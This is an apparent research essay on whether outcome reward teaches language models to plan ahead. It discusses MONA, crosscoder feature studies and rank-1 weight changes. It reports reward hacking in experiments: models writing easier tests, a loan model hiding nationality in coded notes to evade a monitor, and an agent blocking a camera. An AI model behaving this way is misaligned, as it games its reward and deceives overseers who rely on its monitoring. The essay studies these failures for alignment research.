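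Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) gives each step credit only for its own reward, so writing easier tests no longer increases the reward for that step. In ten runs, this prevented the hack of writing easier tests without anyone having to detect it. The models wrote much better code than with ordinary training, although they earned a lower measured reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference using Everitt and colleagues' definition of control incentives. They prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning an action has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while under MONA it has one only on the current state and reward. To preserve useful long-term behavior, an overseer can add approval for actions that look likely to help later. The foresight then comes from the overseer's judgment, not from observed results. If the approval depends on those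 results, multi-step hacks can return.

In the other two experiments, MONA also prevented unwanted behavior that ordinary training produced. In one, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in coded wording and use it in the final decision. In the other, a simple agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

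These experiments give stronger evidence for the incentive than any comparison of base and trained models. But they don't show that the first step involved foresight, because the model could have developed a habit of writing easy tests after a few happened to earn more reward. A "step" in the coding experiment is an entire response, so under MONA each token still gets credit for its effects on the rest of that response. MONA removes the reward for a multi-step hack but can't stop a model from attempting one for some other reason.

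*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical toy model, predicts that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks is more likely to strengthen reasoning about how to get reward, relative to habits that work on only one task. If the same amount of training is spread evenly over 100 tasks instead of one, a habit that works on only one task gets a hundredth of the updates, while a strategy that works on all of them benefits from every update. In the toy model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. If this prediction is right, single-task experiments may underestimate how much outcome reward encourages looking ahead.

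### Features before and after reward

We can't distinguish a habit from foresight by outputs alone, so it would help to compare a model's internal features before and after reward. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same mathematics dataset. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, and the other received an outcome reward.

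To compare the versions, they trained a sparse crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes the hidden states of several models with one shared set of features. It can therefore show whether a feature is about equally strong in all of the models or belongs mainly to one. Imitation quickly produced many features specific to the new model and weakened some of the base model's features. Reward training changed the features more gradually and left most of the base model's features in place.

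Next, Shi and colleagues took questions outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the trained model just before it answered. They found 50 such features shared by all five benchmarks in the smaller model, and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the reward-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Strengthening them in the base models produced correct answers on 12.5% to 56%.

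They conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge but didn't naturally use it. However, their choice of questions makes these effects look larger. They used only questions that the trained model had answered correctly and the base model had failed, so any change could only lower the trained model's score or raise the base model's.

Some of the gain may also come from learning how to answer. On a commonsense test with five options per question, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, about what guessing would give, and reward training on mathematics raised its score to 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B already scored 77.6% before reward training and scored 76.1% after it. One possible explanation is that the smaller model mainly learned to handle the format of the questions.

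Reward training may change a model's weights in a surprisingly simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that they could recover over 99% of the performance gain with only the largest rank-1 part of the weight change. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 8,192 numbers can describe a rank-1 change, while an arbitrary change takes nearly 17 million. This seems more like adjusting existing computation than building a new search procedure, but a small change could also make a model use a search procedure it had already learned in pretraining.

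None of these studies compared lookahead inside the same model before and after outcome reward. Shi and colleagues did not test whether their features represented later tokens, and Cai and colleagues studied changes in the weights rather than lookahead. The experiments with parity, graphs and grammars scored what the models wrote.

### Planning in text and planning in a forward pass

A reasoning model can write a plan, try it, find a mistake and start again before giving its answer. Each new token can build on the plan already in the text, so the model needs much less lookahead within a single forward pass. Better planning over a whole answer therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain more information about later tokens.

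In the parity task, an extreme example, reward made the model much better at solving the problem by training it to write out intermediate steps. A model that gave the product immediately would need far more internal computation than one that wrote out 50 running products. Longer answers in reasoning models may also substitute written steps for internal computation. Yue and colleagues found long solutions with self-checking among the base model's samples, so a model can write this way before it is trained with reward.

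In the grammar and circuit tasks, reward instead led models to skip written steps. A model that goes directly from bae to a, without writing bc, must either work out both replacements internally or remember their combined result. The circuit model handled new variable names, so remembered strings can't fully explain its success. This suggests that outcome reward can increase how much a model works out before it writes the next step. But combining two steps is different from representing a later word and choosing earlier words to prepare for it.

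The length limit probably explains much of this contrast. In the parity task, worked answers fit easily within the limit and were almost always correct, so longer answers earned more reward. In the grammar, the longest single-step solutions didn't fit, so only shorter ones could earn reward. Outcome reward favors whichever method succeeds under the training conditions, which may involve more or less internal lookahead.

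A direct test of whether outcome reward improves planning could compare the same model saved just before and just after that training. Researchers could ask both versions to answer without writing any reasoning, then replace the internal representation of a later word and measure how the earlier words change. They would also need a third version trained by next-token likelihood on correct answers, since more practice with the task could improve planning without any reward. Comparing only cases where all three versions succeed would help avoid mistaking better instruction following for better planning.
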